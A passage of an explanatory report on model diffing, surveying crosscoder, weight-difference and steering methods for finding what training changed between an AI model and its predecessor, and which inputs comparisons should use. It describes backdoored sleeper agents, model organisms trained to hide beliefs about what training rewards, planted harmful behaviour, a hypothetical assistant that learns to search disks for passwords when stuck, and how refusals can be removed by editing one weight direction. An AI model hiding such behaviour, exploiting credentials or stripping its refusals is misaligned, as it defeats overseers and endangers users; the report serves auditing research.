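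Kassem and colleagues attribute ordinary crosscoders' trouble with narrow fine-tuning to this bias. Consistent with this, the exclusive features that crosscoders find tend to be active more often than the shared ones, which suggests that an exclusive feature has to be useful on a lot of text for a crosscoder to learn it. Stage-wise diffing avoids this particular bias because it never trains on both models at once.

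In one variant, Minder and colleagues removed the bias by giving each model its own allowance of active features, so that exclusive features no longer had to compete with shared ones. The crosscoder then classified more features as exclusive to the fine-tuned model, but most of the additional ones duplicated concepts that both models had.

A crosscoder can also miss a change in how often a model uses a concept. Each feature has one activity for both models, so the crosscoder cannot directly record that the candidate now applies an old concept where the reference did not. Depending on how training divides up the text, the change may be hidden in a shared feature or appear as a new feature.

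### Features that only look new

The opposite error was common in the first crosscoders. Minder and colleagues trained one on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using the design that Lindsey and colleagues had introduced for Claude 3 Sonnet. Of the crosscoder's 73,728 features, 3,176 seemed to belong only to the chat model, which would make them products of chat training, but most were present in both models.

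The errors came from the L1 penalty, which the original design adds to the loss to keep most features inactive. For each active feature, the penalty equals the feature's activity times the summed lengths of its two directions, times a constant that sets the penalty's strength. This penalty distorts the comparison in two ways.

Complete shrinkage can make a concept look new when the base model already had it. Suppose a concept contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activations and 0.3 to the base model's, and that training minimises, for each model, half the squared error plus 0.3 times the length of the concept's direction. The best length is then the true contribution minus 0.3, which is 0.7 for the chat model and zero for the base model. The relative norm is therefore 1.0, the same as for a concept that only the chat model has.

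The second is latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a feature). Suppose a concept has a direction of length 1 in both models and an activity of 2. If the crosscoder represents it with one shared feature, the sparsity penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. If it uses two features with the same activity, one for each model, the penalty is 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. Both options also reconstruct the activations equally well, so training doesn't favor the correct description, the shared feature. When training produces two features instead, the list of differences gains two entries for a concept that is the same in both models.

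To test for these errors, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take a feature that supposedly belongs only to the chat model and find the multiplier that makes its direction best fit the base model's activations. They then do the same for the chat model and divide the first multiplier by the second. Suppose the feature is active on 100 tokens, and the chat model has the concept at full strength on all of them. If the base model has it at full strength on 70 and not at all on the rest, the multipliers are 0.7 for the base model and 1 for the chat model, so the ratio is 0.7. A ratio near zero means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means that both models have it about equally.

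The test can also identify the cause. After complete shrinkage, the base model's share of the concept is in the part of its activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. After latent decoupling, it is in the reconstructed part, because other features represent it. Minder and colleagues therefore run the calculation on each part separately.

They also found direct evidence of decoupling. In 109 pairs, a feature assigned only to the chat model pointed in nearly the same direction as one assigned only to the base model. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active on different text. Both models seem to have had the concept but used it in different contexts. This is a real change, but "new feature" is the wrong label for it.

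The remedy was to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features per token. With an average of 100 features per token and a batch of 1,000 tokens, the crosscoder keeps the 100,000 strongest activities in the batch and sets the rest to zero. Training no longer penalises long directions, so it doesn't push weak contributions to zero. A shared feature counts once towards the limit and a decoupled pair counts twice, so training now favours the correct description.

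Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. The table shows how many features each kind assigned to the fine-tuned model alone, and how many of those assignments counted as false because latent scaling gave the feature a ratio above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1 penalty: exclusive | of which false | BatchTopK: exclusive | of which false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
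| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The fix saves reviewers a lot of wasted reading, and the remaining features are easier to interpret. In the Gemma chat model, they include one for users stating false information, one for questions about the model's own feelings, and several for different reasons to refuse. The earlier crosscoder for Claude 3 Sonnet used the same kind of penalty, so some of the four to five thousand features it assigned to the fine-tuned model were probably artefacts.

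The last two rows show zeros even though the medical model had been trained on medical texts and the Qwen model on reasoning problems with extended reinforcement learning. In the medical model, latent scaling still found 55 features with a ratio below 0.4, but none reached the cut-off for the exclusive list. Similarly, 301 features in the Gemma chat model had a ratio below 0.2, but only 134 were on the list. A developer that reported only the exclusive features would have left out at least 167 that the stricter test identified as specific to the chat model.

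Shared features can hide changes too, because two directions of equal length have a relative norm of 0.5 wherever they point. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, only 61% of the 62,373 shared features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their two directions. In the other 24,000 or so, the two directions differed by more than about 26 degrees. Minder and colleagues say they left the shared features relatively unexplored, so nobody knows how many of these differences affect behaviour. Reading these 24,000 features at a minute each would take about ten working weeks, compared with a little over two hours for the 134 exclusive features.

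### A crosscoder trained on the difference

The joint loss rewards the crosscoder for describing what the models have in common, so Kassem and colleagues added a second loss that rewards it for describing how they differ. Their Delta-Crosscoder (2026) subtracts the reference's activations from the candidate's and predicts this difference by multiplying each feature's activity by d_A − d_B and summing the results. The delta loss is the squared error of this prediction.

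A fifth of the dictionary is reserved for shared features, which are allowed more activity. The delta loss leaves them out, so only the remaining features can explain the difference. Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder also divides the dictionary, reserving part of it for each model.

Kassem and colleagues also changed the text they ran the models on. They took 200,000 general prompts, had the reference answer half and the candidate answer the other half, and ran both models on all the prompts and answers. This included the candidate's own answers, where an effect of the fine-tuning is most likely to show. These prompts and answers made up about a tenth of the 200 million tokens they used. The rest was web text, ordinary conversations and, where available, the fine-tuning data. Removing the fine-tuning data did not change the results much in the two settings they tested,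 which matters for outside reviewers who cannot obtain it.

They tested the method on ten model organisms with between one and nine billion parameters. Two had learned a false fact, such as that professional bakers heat the oven to 450°F for a cake. One played a guessing game while concealing the word "gold", and one had developed a preference for cats after training on seemingly unrelated numbers. The other six had trained on narrow sets of harmful advice and become harmful more broadly.

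For each organism, the researchers took the three features with the most one-sided relative norms. They counted a success if steering with one of these features produced or suppressed the planted behaviour and the text that most activated that feature fitted the behaviour. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms. A crosscoder with designated shared features but no delta loss succeeded on six. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four with a budget of 400 features per token, and on four or five with a budget of 200 (the paper gives both figures).

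Ten successes out of ten support a claim that the method catches at least 74% of such flaws, by the same standard under which six out of six supports 60%. Even that is generous, because six of the ten organisms are variations on one design and the researchers knew what they were looking for when they judged whether steering had worked. They mislabel the other methods' misses as false positives, so "0% false positives" here means that the Delta-Crosscoder missed none of the planted flaws.

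To test for false alarms, the researchers ran a separate experiment in which they applied the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms of the features outside the shared group all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method evidently does not report a large difference where none exists. An ordinary product update is a harder case, because it contains thousands of real but harmless differences that could outrank a dangerous one. A reviewer who reads only the top three features could easily miss it.

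The Activation Difference Lens, the method behind *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did about as well as the Delta-Crosscoder without using a dictionary. It examines the raw difference between the two models' activations, and an AI agent then tests its guesses by questioning the model. Kassem and colleagues gave a language model the Delta-Crosscoder's strongest examples and two steered answers, and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. The Delta-Crosscoder scored about as well as the lens on the harmful models and false facts. Both had perfect scores on the guessing game, and the lens did better on the liking for cats. The lens's scores were the best its developers had reported, so the comparison if anything favours the lens.

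The steering results also suggest that "exclusive to the candidate" may mean only that training made an existing possibility more likely. When Kassem and colleagues added the direction for the baking error to the original model, the model began to endorse the false claim, which it normally rejects. The direction therefore had an effect in the original model, even though that model seldom used it. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that when a feature appears to be absent from the original model, the model may still have representations that could produce the behaviour.

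### Comparing the weights

If the two models have the same architecture, a developer can skip the dictionary and subtract one model's weights from the other's. The difference contains the entire change that training made and doesn't depend on the choice of text, but it is hard to interpret.

The simplest summary of the change in a model's weights is its size. For each weight matrix, the developer squares every change, adds up the squares and takes the square root, then divides by the result of the same calculation on the original weights. This shows how much each layer changed. Minder and colleagues cite studies that found fine-tuning often changes the upper layers most.

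The main directions of the change are more useful. Singular value decomposition splits the difference between two matrices into a sum of simple pieces, each with an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ. For input activations x, each piece adds σ × (v·x) × u to the output, where v·x measures how much of v the activations contain. If a few pieces account for most of the difference's size, a reviewer can concentrate on them. Studies that Minder and colleagues cite suggest that this is realistic, since fine-tuning seems to need only a few directions.

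*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* still provides the strongest published evidence that weight changes can separate harmful from harmless training. However, its test compares against known updates, and a new kind of harm may resemble none of them.

The size of a change to a model's weights is by itself a poor guide to its effect, because a small change in the right place can remove a whole behaviour. Earlier work that Barez and colleagues describe found that intervening on a single direction in a model's activations can strongly affect whether it refuses requests. One way to abliterate a model, or remove its refusals, is to edit its matrices so that their outputs have no component along that direction. If a matrix has 4,096 output directions and uses them equally, erasing one changes the matrix by 1/√4,096, or about 1.6%. A random change of the same size, spread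 across the whole matrix, would typically alter its output along the refusal direction by about 1.6%, whereas the edit removes that output entirely.

A small change can also have a large effect when a model is almost evenly split between two responses. Suppose a model starts its answer to a dangerous request with a refusal 55% of the time and with "Sure" 45% of the time. A slight change in the weights could reverse those probabilities, and the rest of the answer would usually follow from its opening. Minder and colleagues found that the difference between Gemma's base and chat models was more than three times as large over the first nine tokens they measured as over whole answers.

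Comparing weights has one clear advantage over comparing activations when the new model is a sleeper agent. The piece that implements the backdoor may have an input direction v that appears only when the trigger is in the prompt. On all other text v·x is zero and the piece adds nothing, so a comparison of activations misses it even though it is present in the weights. But a reviewer comparing the weights would see only two lists of numbers, u and v, and would still have to find out what text makes v appear.

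Researchers can also test whether the weights of two checkpoints are connected by measuring the model's loss along a straight line between them. If the loss rises and falls again, the checkpoints probably work differently. If it stays flat, Barez and colleagues warn, the mechanisms may still differ, so this test too is better at detecting differences than at ruling them out. They also describe a recent method that lies between comparing weights and comparing activations. Researchers train a small correction that makes part of the original model reproduce the computation of the fine-tuned one, then study the correction.

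### What the reconstruction leaves out

A dictionary never reproduces the activations perfectly. Researchers usually report its explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that it reproduces. The Delta-Crosscoders reached between 72% and 80%, and Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma reached about 88%. No feature describes the remainder, which is called reconstruction error.

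A dictionary can explain most of the variance and still miss the change, because explained variance is an average over everything the models do. A dictionary that explains 88% could be missing a behaviour that accounts for a thousandth of the variation. In Kassem and colleagues' tests, the BatchTopK crosscoder with a budget of 400 had the highest explained variance of the four methods on all five Llama organisms, but it did not find the planted change in any of them. For the baking error, it explained 78% of the variance, while the Delta-Crosscoder explained 73% and found the error.

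Minder and colleagues measured more directly how much of the change in behaviour their crosscoders had captured. They modified the base model's activations in the middle of the network, ran them through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting next-token predictions were from the chat model's own. With unmodified base activations, this gap shows how much the two models differ. Adding a set of features from the dictionary should narrow the gap if those features are responsible for the difference.

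Adding everything the crosscoder had recorded about the chat model closed 59% of the gap over 512 conversations, and 78% over the first nine tokens. The relative norm was also a useful guide in the BatchTopK version. The half of the selected features with the most one-sided norms closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens, while the other half closed 6%.

They then ran the reverse test, keeping the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model and adding only the chat model's reconstruction error, the part that no feature described. Over whole answers, the error closed slightly more of the gap than the features had. The two shares overlap, so they do not add up to 100%, but the error contained at least as much information about the change in behaviour as the features did. Over the first nine tokens, it closed less than half as much of the gap as the features did.

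These crosscoders captured the start of the chat model's answers well, but the rest much less well. The weaker result is the relevant one for the invented coding assistant, which writes long programs and works through many steps. The test used small models and a single layer, and a larger dictionary might do better. A developer could run the same test on its own two models and publish the share of the gap between them that its features close. A regulator would learn far more from that than from the explained variance.

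Changes hidden in the reconstruction error are harder to find. Latent scaling detects complete shrinkage by searching that error, but it can look only for features already in the dictionary, so it cannot find a change that the dictionary never learned as a feature.

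## Reinforcement learning, capability gains and features with no counterpart

Most experiments on crosscoders compare a small model with a fine-tuned version of itself. A company's next release may differ much more from its predecessor, and the argument from comparison weakens as the differences grow.

A narrow fine-tune is the easiest case. If the developer of the coding assistant trains it briefly on examples in one new programming language, the new version has the same architecture and nearly the same weights. A feature that both versions share is therefore the same part of the same network, and people's experience with the old version is directly relevant to it.

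Months of reinforcement learning on difficult programming tasks would be harder to review. The new version would still start from the old weights, but the developer would have set only the tasks and the scoring. Reviewers can at least read the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, whereas in reinforcement learning the model produces its own attempts and can learn a trick that nobody wrote down.

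If the developer starts again with a new pretraining run, the two models share no weights. The thousandth activation in one network doesn't correspond to the thousandth in the other, even if the layouts are identical. A "shared" feature is then only a statistical match, meaning that the crosscoder found one feature whose activity helps reconstruct both models' activations. Two separately trained assistants could both have a feature for access credentials and do quite different things when they encounter them. The old model's good record therefore gives little reason to trust how the new one handles credentials.

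### A crosscoder for unrelated models

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, February 2026) describes the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which is designed to compare models with different architectures. Its dictionary has three sections, one for each model and one for features they share. To compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 6,554 of the 131,072 features for each model and left the other 117,964 for both.

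A feature in Llama's section has no direction in Qwen, so its relative norm is exactly 1. An ordinary crosscoder practically never produces such a feature. Among the 500 features most specific to Llama in the ordinary crosscoder, the average relative norm was 0.89.

The loss that training minimises is

‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + 0.03 × L_aux

where x_A and x_B are the two models' activations. The crosscoder builds x̂_A from A's own section and the shared section, and x̂_B from B's own section and the shared section. The last term puts idle features to work on whatever the active ones failed to reconstruct. Since a feature in A's section cannot reduce B's error, training has no reason to turn it into a compromise between the models.

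The researchers trained the DFC on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from real conversations with chatbots. The two models split text into tokens differently, so the activations had to be aligned before they could be paired. For example, if one model's tokenizer treats "1989" as a single token and the other's splits it into "198" and "9", the procedure extends the shorter piece until the text matches, then pairs the activations at the last token of each piece. It aligned more than 99% of 1,000 test texts.

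Jiralerspong and Bricken measured how many exclusive features the method finds by simulating two models whose concepts they knew. The models had 2,048 concepts between them, of which 51 belonged only to the first model and 51 only to the second. Each artificial activation combined a few concepts, and the researchers applied a random transformation to the second model's activations to imitate a different architecture.

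The DFC outperformed an ordinary crosscoder at finding exclusive concepts by the widest margin when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, which the researchers consider the realistic condition. All the designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter for the DFC. Some of its false alarms were shared concepts placed in the wrong section, and others were features that matched no concept. The task is probably harder with real models, because in this test every exclusive concept was wholly absent from the other model.

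For real models, the researchers devised an exclusivity score that does not depend on the crosscoder. They train a linear map to convert one model's activations into the other's and use it to translate a feature's direction. They then steer each model with its version of the feature, and Claude Opus 4.1 rates how similar the effects are, from 1 (different) to 5 (identical). The score is 6 minus that rating, so a score of 5 means the translated feature did not reproduce the original's effect.

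The DFC's exclusive features had scores clustered near 5, while many of the ordinary crosscoder's exclusive features scored only 1. The two designs scored almost the same on shared features. The researchers had discarded features that were inactive, uninterpretable or without a clear steering effect, so the scores cover only the features that remained. A high score could also mean that the map translates rare concepts badly, since it minimises the average error over ordinary text.

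### What the method found, and how reliably

In Qwen, the DFC found a broad feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, along with narrower ones for the party's positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to poorer countries. Steering with the broad feature changed Qwen's answers on 30 test prompts but had almost no effect on Llama's. In GPT-OSS-20B, besides the feature for copyright refusals, the DFC found one that made the model insist that it was ChatGPT. When the researchers suppressed the copyright feature, the model produced lyrics that were mostly invented.

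Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political features, but the copyright feature surprised them. This makes it their best evidence that a comparison can reveal differences nobody was looking for. However, they found it by first filtering the list for features whose automatically written descriptions sounded concerning, and that filter would have missed a badly described feature.

Anthropic reports that the party-alignment feature appeared in all five runs and American exceptionalism in four. Three runs used exclusive sections of 5% with different random starting points, and the other two used smaller sections of 1% and 3%. American exceptionalism appeared in both runs with smaller sections but in only two of the three at 5%. The narrower political features appeared in two or three of the five runs.

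Five successes out of five support a claim that the method finds such a feature at least 55% of the time, and four out of five support only 34%. If a dangerous feature turns up in two runs out of three, a developer who trains one crosscoder has a one-in-three chance of missing it. Training three would cut that to about 4%, provided the runs fail independently. Each run took about a day on a single processor, so repeating it takes little compute compared with training the model.

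The researchers also choose the size of the exclusive sections before training begins. At 1%, each model gets about 1,311 exclusive features, and at 5% it gets 6,554. The crosscoder would reserve just as many even if the two models were identical, so a developer cannot report that "only 5% of the features are new" as a finding. Lindsey and colleagues, by contrast, measured the half of one per cent that they reported for Claude 3 Sonnet.

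The reserved sections may make the comparison worse when the models are closely related. In preliminary experiments on base models and their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", a known fault in which the same concept appears separately for each model. A developer comparing an ordinary update with its predecessor may do better with a method designed for fine-tuning, such as the Delta-Crosscoder.

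### What a missing counterpart can mean

Suppose a comparison finds a feature that is active on passwords left in log files, and assigns it only to the new coding assistant. The assistant may have learned a concept its predecessor lacked. Alternatively, the predecessor may have had one general feature for passwords, which training split into one for passwords the user supplied and another for passwords the assistant came across. Or both models may have the same feature, and the crosscoder assigned it to the wrong section.

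Even a finer division of an old concept may matter a great deal, because an assistant that distinguishes the two kinds of password is better able both to respect the difference and to exploit it.

The developer can test whether the predecessor already had the information by training a simple classifier on the predecessor's activations to predict when the new feature is active. If the classifier succeeds, the concept isn't entirely new, although the candidate may now represent it more distinctly. If the classifier also succeeds using only the predecessor's general password feature, the crosscoder has probably mislabelled the feature, and no split has occurred. If there had been a split, the general feature would be active on both kinds of password and would not distinguish between them.

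Retraining the dictionary helps to expose artefacts, but the test is noisy. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, cite a finding that only about 30% of features match when researchers train a large sparse autoencoder twice from different random starting points. In their own 15-feature dictionary, 93% matched. A feature that disappears in the second run may therefore be real, as the American exceptionalism feature was. Steering is better evidence, because a feature that reliably changes behaviour does something in the model whichever section of the dictionary it is in.

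The hardest claim to establish is that the predecessor lacks the concept altogether. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a distinct direction for party alignment with no direct linear equivalent in Llama. Llama can still describe the party's positions accurately.

### New skills from old features

Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at something while adding almost no exclusive features. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same base model on the same mathematical data. One learned from worked solutions written by another model, and the other learned by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers.

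Reinforcement learning raised the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on a set of 500 competition problems from 26% to 77%, while training on worked solutions raised it to 68%. On a science quiz, the model's score rose from 78.5% to 89.5% after reinforcement learning but fell to 51.8% after training on worked solutions.

Crosscoders showed many features specific to the copy trained on worked solutions and very few specific to the copy trained with reinforcement learning. By this measure, the reinforcement learning copy had changed less, although it was more capable and had improved more broadly. Shi and colleagues used the L1 penalty, which Minder and colleagues found creates false exclusive features, so the list for the copy trained on worked solutions is probably too long. The short list for reinforcement learning is more credible, because Minder and colleagues' corrected method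 found no exclusive features in a reasoning model.

Shi and colleagues also compared checkpoints during training. The 50 most distinctive features stayed much the same from one checkpoint to the next while the model was learning from worked solutions, but changed almost completely during most of the reinforcement learning. They interpret this as continual reorganisation. Some of the change may be noise, because they trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and a ranking of features that are all nearly shared would be unstable anyway.

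To find the source of the improvement, they looked for features that were more active in the reinforcement learning copy than in the base model on questions that only the copy got right. Fifty such features appeared in all five subjects in the smaller model, and 16 did in a seven-billion-parameter one. Switching them off made the trained copies fail on 14% to 46% of these questions, depending on the subject. Amplifying them in the base models produced correct answers to 12.5% to 56% of the questions.

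The second result is weaker than it looks because the base model had answered all of these questions wrong, so any disturbance that changed its answers could only raise the score. On a question with four options, switching at random to one of the other three would give the right answer a third of the time. Still, the results fit the idea that reinforcement learning mostly changes how strongly a model uses features it already has.

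Venhoff and colleagues provide better evidence, because they rebuilt the skill. They sorted the sentences that a reasoning model writes into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a direction that makes the base model take that step. The base model then wrote the answers. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which direction to apply. The table shows how much of the accuracy gap this combination closed.

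| Base model's size | How the reasoning model learned | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Reinforcement learning | 83% | 95% |
| 1.5 billion | Reinforcement learning | 71% | 83% |
| 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | 88% | 50% |
| 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% |
| 32 billion | Worked solutions | 32% | 15% |
| 32 billion | Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning | 29% | 14% |

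On average, the method closed 76% of the gap for models trained only with reinforcement learning and 11% for those trained only on worked solutions. Among the reinforcement learning models, it steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. Steering with random directions of the same size made the base model do worse than no steering. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has.

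On competition maths, the method closed more than 80% of the gap for the two smallest models but only 50% to 60% for the two largest, so some of what the larger models learned may be new. Commercial models usually get both kinds of training and may resemble the last row of the table more than the fourth. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figures for worked solutions could reflect a limit of their method.

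Reviewers can also find that a new model uses an old feature in a new way. Reasoning models often backtrack by writing "Wait" and trying another approach. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the cause in a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They ran the original Llama on the reasoning model's text and computed a direction from the original's activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each change of approach. Adding that direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack much more often, but adding it to the original Llama's did not.

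The corresponding directions in the two models had a cosine similarity of 0.74, so the 0.7 cut-off that Bricken and colleagues used would not have flagged the direction as changed. Venhoff and colleagues recovered almost none of the gap for the same pair of models, which fits, because the original Llama has the direction but lacks whatever turns it into backtracking. A crosscoder would probably list the direction as shared, even though the later layers do something new with it.

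Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model. The direction was also active in many places where no backtracking followed, so it cannot be the whole mechanism, and it does not simply make the word "wait" more likely. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) reports crosscoder features that promote "Wait" and related words, which suggests that a behaviour may involve both features that are easy to label and features that are not.

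Even where reinforcement learning produces exclusive features, they may represent only part of the skill. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compared a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call software tools. The researchers trained 48 crosscoders, 36 of them DFCs. Amplifying one exclusive feature in the trained model raised the share of prompts on which it named a suitable tool by 65 percentage points. With an ordinary crosscoder, a similar gain took 33 features. The experiment used only 40 prompts, but the effect was large.

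The strongest exclusive features mostly detected the standard format of a tool call, which suggests that the comparison had not isolated the new skill in a single feature. Amplifying 38 shared features gave almost as large a gain, 62.5 points. When the researchers passed the base model's activations through the crosscoder and back, the base model named a suitable tool on 6.8% of prompts, up from none, though it never used the right format. They infer that the shared features carry part of the ability to choose a tool.

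With 5% sections, the trained model's gain from reconstruction fell from 34.8 to 25.8 points when they penalised activity in the exclusive sections. They therefore call the exclusive section a filter that concentrates what is most specific to the model, rather than a sink that collects the entire difference. These results can be trusted only so far, because the crosscoders were altering the trained model's behaviour as well as describing it. The model named a suitable tool on only 19% of prompts by itself and on 50% after reconstruction, but accurate reconstruction should have left the score about the same.

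The invented developer faces the same problem if it gives its assistant a long course of reinforcement learning. Suppose the old assistant could already search a disk for passwords but did so only when asked, and the new one has learned that searching helps whenever it is stuck on a task. The list of exclusive features might contain nothing about passwords. To find the change, reviewers would need to compare when and how strongly the shared features are active in each model. Shi and colleagues did this by encoding each model's activations separately, but they knew which questions the training had helped with, whereas the developer would not know where to look.

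### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6 on many tests and a larger jump in capabilities than most previous releases. Early signs of the model's strength had concerned Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use. Because of this jump in capabilities, Anthropic gave less weight to its experience with earlier models.

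The size of the gap depends on the measure. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, grew by 15.5 points a year before Opus 4.5 and by 28.8 points a year afterwards. Anthropic accepts that the gains were above its previous trend.

The size of the jump varies widely between tests. The first two rows below come from *Overview*, a summary of the system card, and the third comes from *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a forum discussion.

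| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser | 15.2% | 84% |
| CyberGym, a set of security tasks | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 80.8% | 93.9% |

One participant in the forum discussion converted the SWE-bench scores into the length of task each model could complete half the time, and got 6 hours for Opus 4.6 and 34 hours for Mythos Preview. He had not published the calculation because the test stops being informative at some score below 100%, and nobody knew what that score was.

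Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen security tests and concludes that the model was a major advance in building exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw. *How good is Mythos?* is more sceptical about one prominent result. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, in at least one of ten attempts, but Opus 4.6 had already come very close, so being first makes the improvement look larger than it was.

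Opus 4.6 was therefore a reasonable reference for some uses of Mythos Preview and a poor one for others. For software repair, a developer would be comparing two models that mostly succeed at the same work. For unsupervised searches for security flaws, the comparison would be weaker, because what matters is how a model behaves once it has a working exploit, and Opus 4.6 would have had one far less often. The same applies to later models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal security tests but substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of them, so Mythos 5 is the closer reference for security work.

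### Signs that a predecessor is too distant

A developer could decide before a comparison what results would show that the reference is too different from the candidate. One check is whether the reference reaches the situations in which the candidate might misbehave often enough to compare them. Suppose testers want 200 examples of what each model does with a working exploit. At the success rates on the Firefox test, they would need about 240 runs of Mythos Preview and 1,300 of Opus 4.6, which is feasible. If the reference succeeded only once in 10,000 runs, they would need about 2 million runs of it. That would be impractical, and they would have to judge the candidate's conduct without a comparison.

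The developer can also check whether known features still work by translating them from the reference to the candidate, as Jiralerspong and Bricken translated the sycophantic direction. It could start with 20 features it has already tested in the reference, such as those for deception or for recognising a test. If all 20 produce the expected behaviour in the candidate, that supports a claim that at least 86% of such features carry over. If half fail, the label "shared" is only weak evidence that a feature works the same way in both models.

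A developer can test how much of a new skill is new by trying to rebuild it from the predecessor, as Venhoff and colleagues did. If steering the predecessor reproduces most of the candidate's gains, the candidate has probably learned when to use old abilities. If steering recovers little, either the candidate has mechanisms that the predecessor lacks or the method is too weak, and neither would justify relying on the predecessor's record. Recovering most of the gains doesn't guarantee safety either, since a model that has learned to use an old ability at the wrong moment can do a lot of damage.

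The most direct test is to plant the same flaw in models increasingly far from the reference. The developer could take checkpoints from a tenth of the way through reinforcement learning, halfway through and at the end, add a hidden behaviour to a copy of each, and compare each copy with the original reference. The planted change might be among the three most prominent differences at the first checkpoint and five-thousandth at the last. Once it ranks too low for reviewers to reach it, a comparison that finds no problems is very weak evidence of safety. A flaw that arises during training would probably rank too low at a shorter distance from the reference.

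If a long course of reinforcement learning fails these tests, the developer can compare checkpoints that are closer together, but it then has to guard against slow drift. This comparison is not possible with a new pretraining run, because no chain of checkpoints connects the old model to the new one.

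## Which inputs the two models are compared on

A comparison of activations covers only the texts on which researchers ran the two models, however close the candidate is to its reference. "Nothing changed" therefore means only that the method detected no difference on those texts at the layer compared.

An experiment in *Diff Mining* illustrates how the choice of text affects which differences a comparison finds. It used a Llama 3.3 70B model that had been trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI training rewards, and then trained further to hide them. Tokens were ranked by how much their scores had risen compared with the original model. On ordinary web text, the top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for instance, matched a belief that recipes score better if they contain chocolate. On Spanish or multilingual text, the top tokens included words for colours,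 which matched a belief that Spanish answers score better if they name a colour. On school mathematics problems, some top tokens matched a belief about writing probabilities as odds.

The researchers could check the words against the list of 52 beliefs. A reviewer without it would have had little reason to try Spanish and would have had to guess what "chocolate" meant.

### What each kind of text leaves out

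Web text is the usual choice because it is plentiful, varied and public. Most of it is not conversation, so the models process it without acting as assistants. A page of documentation about deleting files may activate a coding assistant's features for deletion, but the assistant does not have to decide whether to delete anything.

Ordinary chat, such as the public LMSYS collection of conversations with chatbots, puts the models in the right role. But if another chatbot wrote the answers, both models only read them, and a habit the candidate shows only in its own answers won't appear. This is a good reason to have the reference and the candidate each write some of the answers, as Kassem and colleagues did.

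Test scenarios can create situations that ordinary text seldom contains, such as a model finding a password in a log file while stuck on a task. But they cover only situations somebody thought of, so a comparison that uses only test scenarios is less likely to find unforeseen problems.

Transcripts of real use are the inputs most like those the candidate will receive, but they come from the reference's customers, who asked for things the reference could do. If the candidate is a coding assistant that can work unattended overnight and the reference cannot, the transcripts contain no overnight sessions. They also record the reference's actions, so a developer learns more by cutting each transcript off at a decision and letting both models continue. Outside reviewers will seldom see these transcripts, because they contain customers' code and conversations.

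The fine-tuning data is the input most likely to reveal a change, because the change came from training on it. Bricken and colleagues could isolate the sleeper agents' features by using such data. But it may not show how training affects behavior on other topics. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice can become harmful in conversations unrelated to money. After reinforcement learning, the developer also needs the model's own attempts at the tasks. Using only a sample of the data is risky, because if an attacker hid a trigger in 50 training documents, a random 1% sample would miss all 50 about 60% of the time.

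Researchers usually mix several kinds of text, which covers more situations but makes each one rarer in the sample. They also cut texts short. Kassem and colleagues stopped at 1,024 tokens, and *Diff Mining* recommends the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts as a default. A coding assistant may write far more than 1,024 tokens on a single task, so a comparison using either limit would miss a change in what it does after its tenth failed attempt.

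### How often a rare trigger comes up

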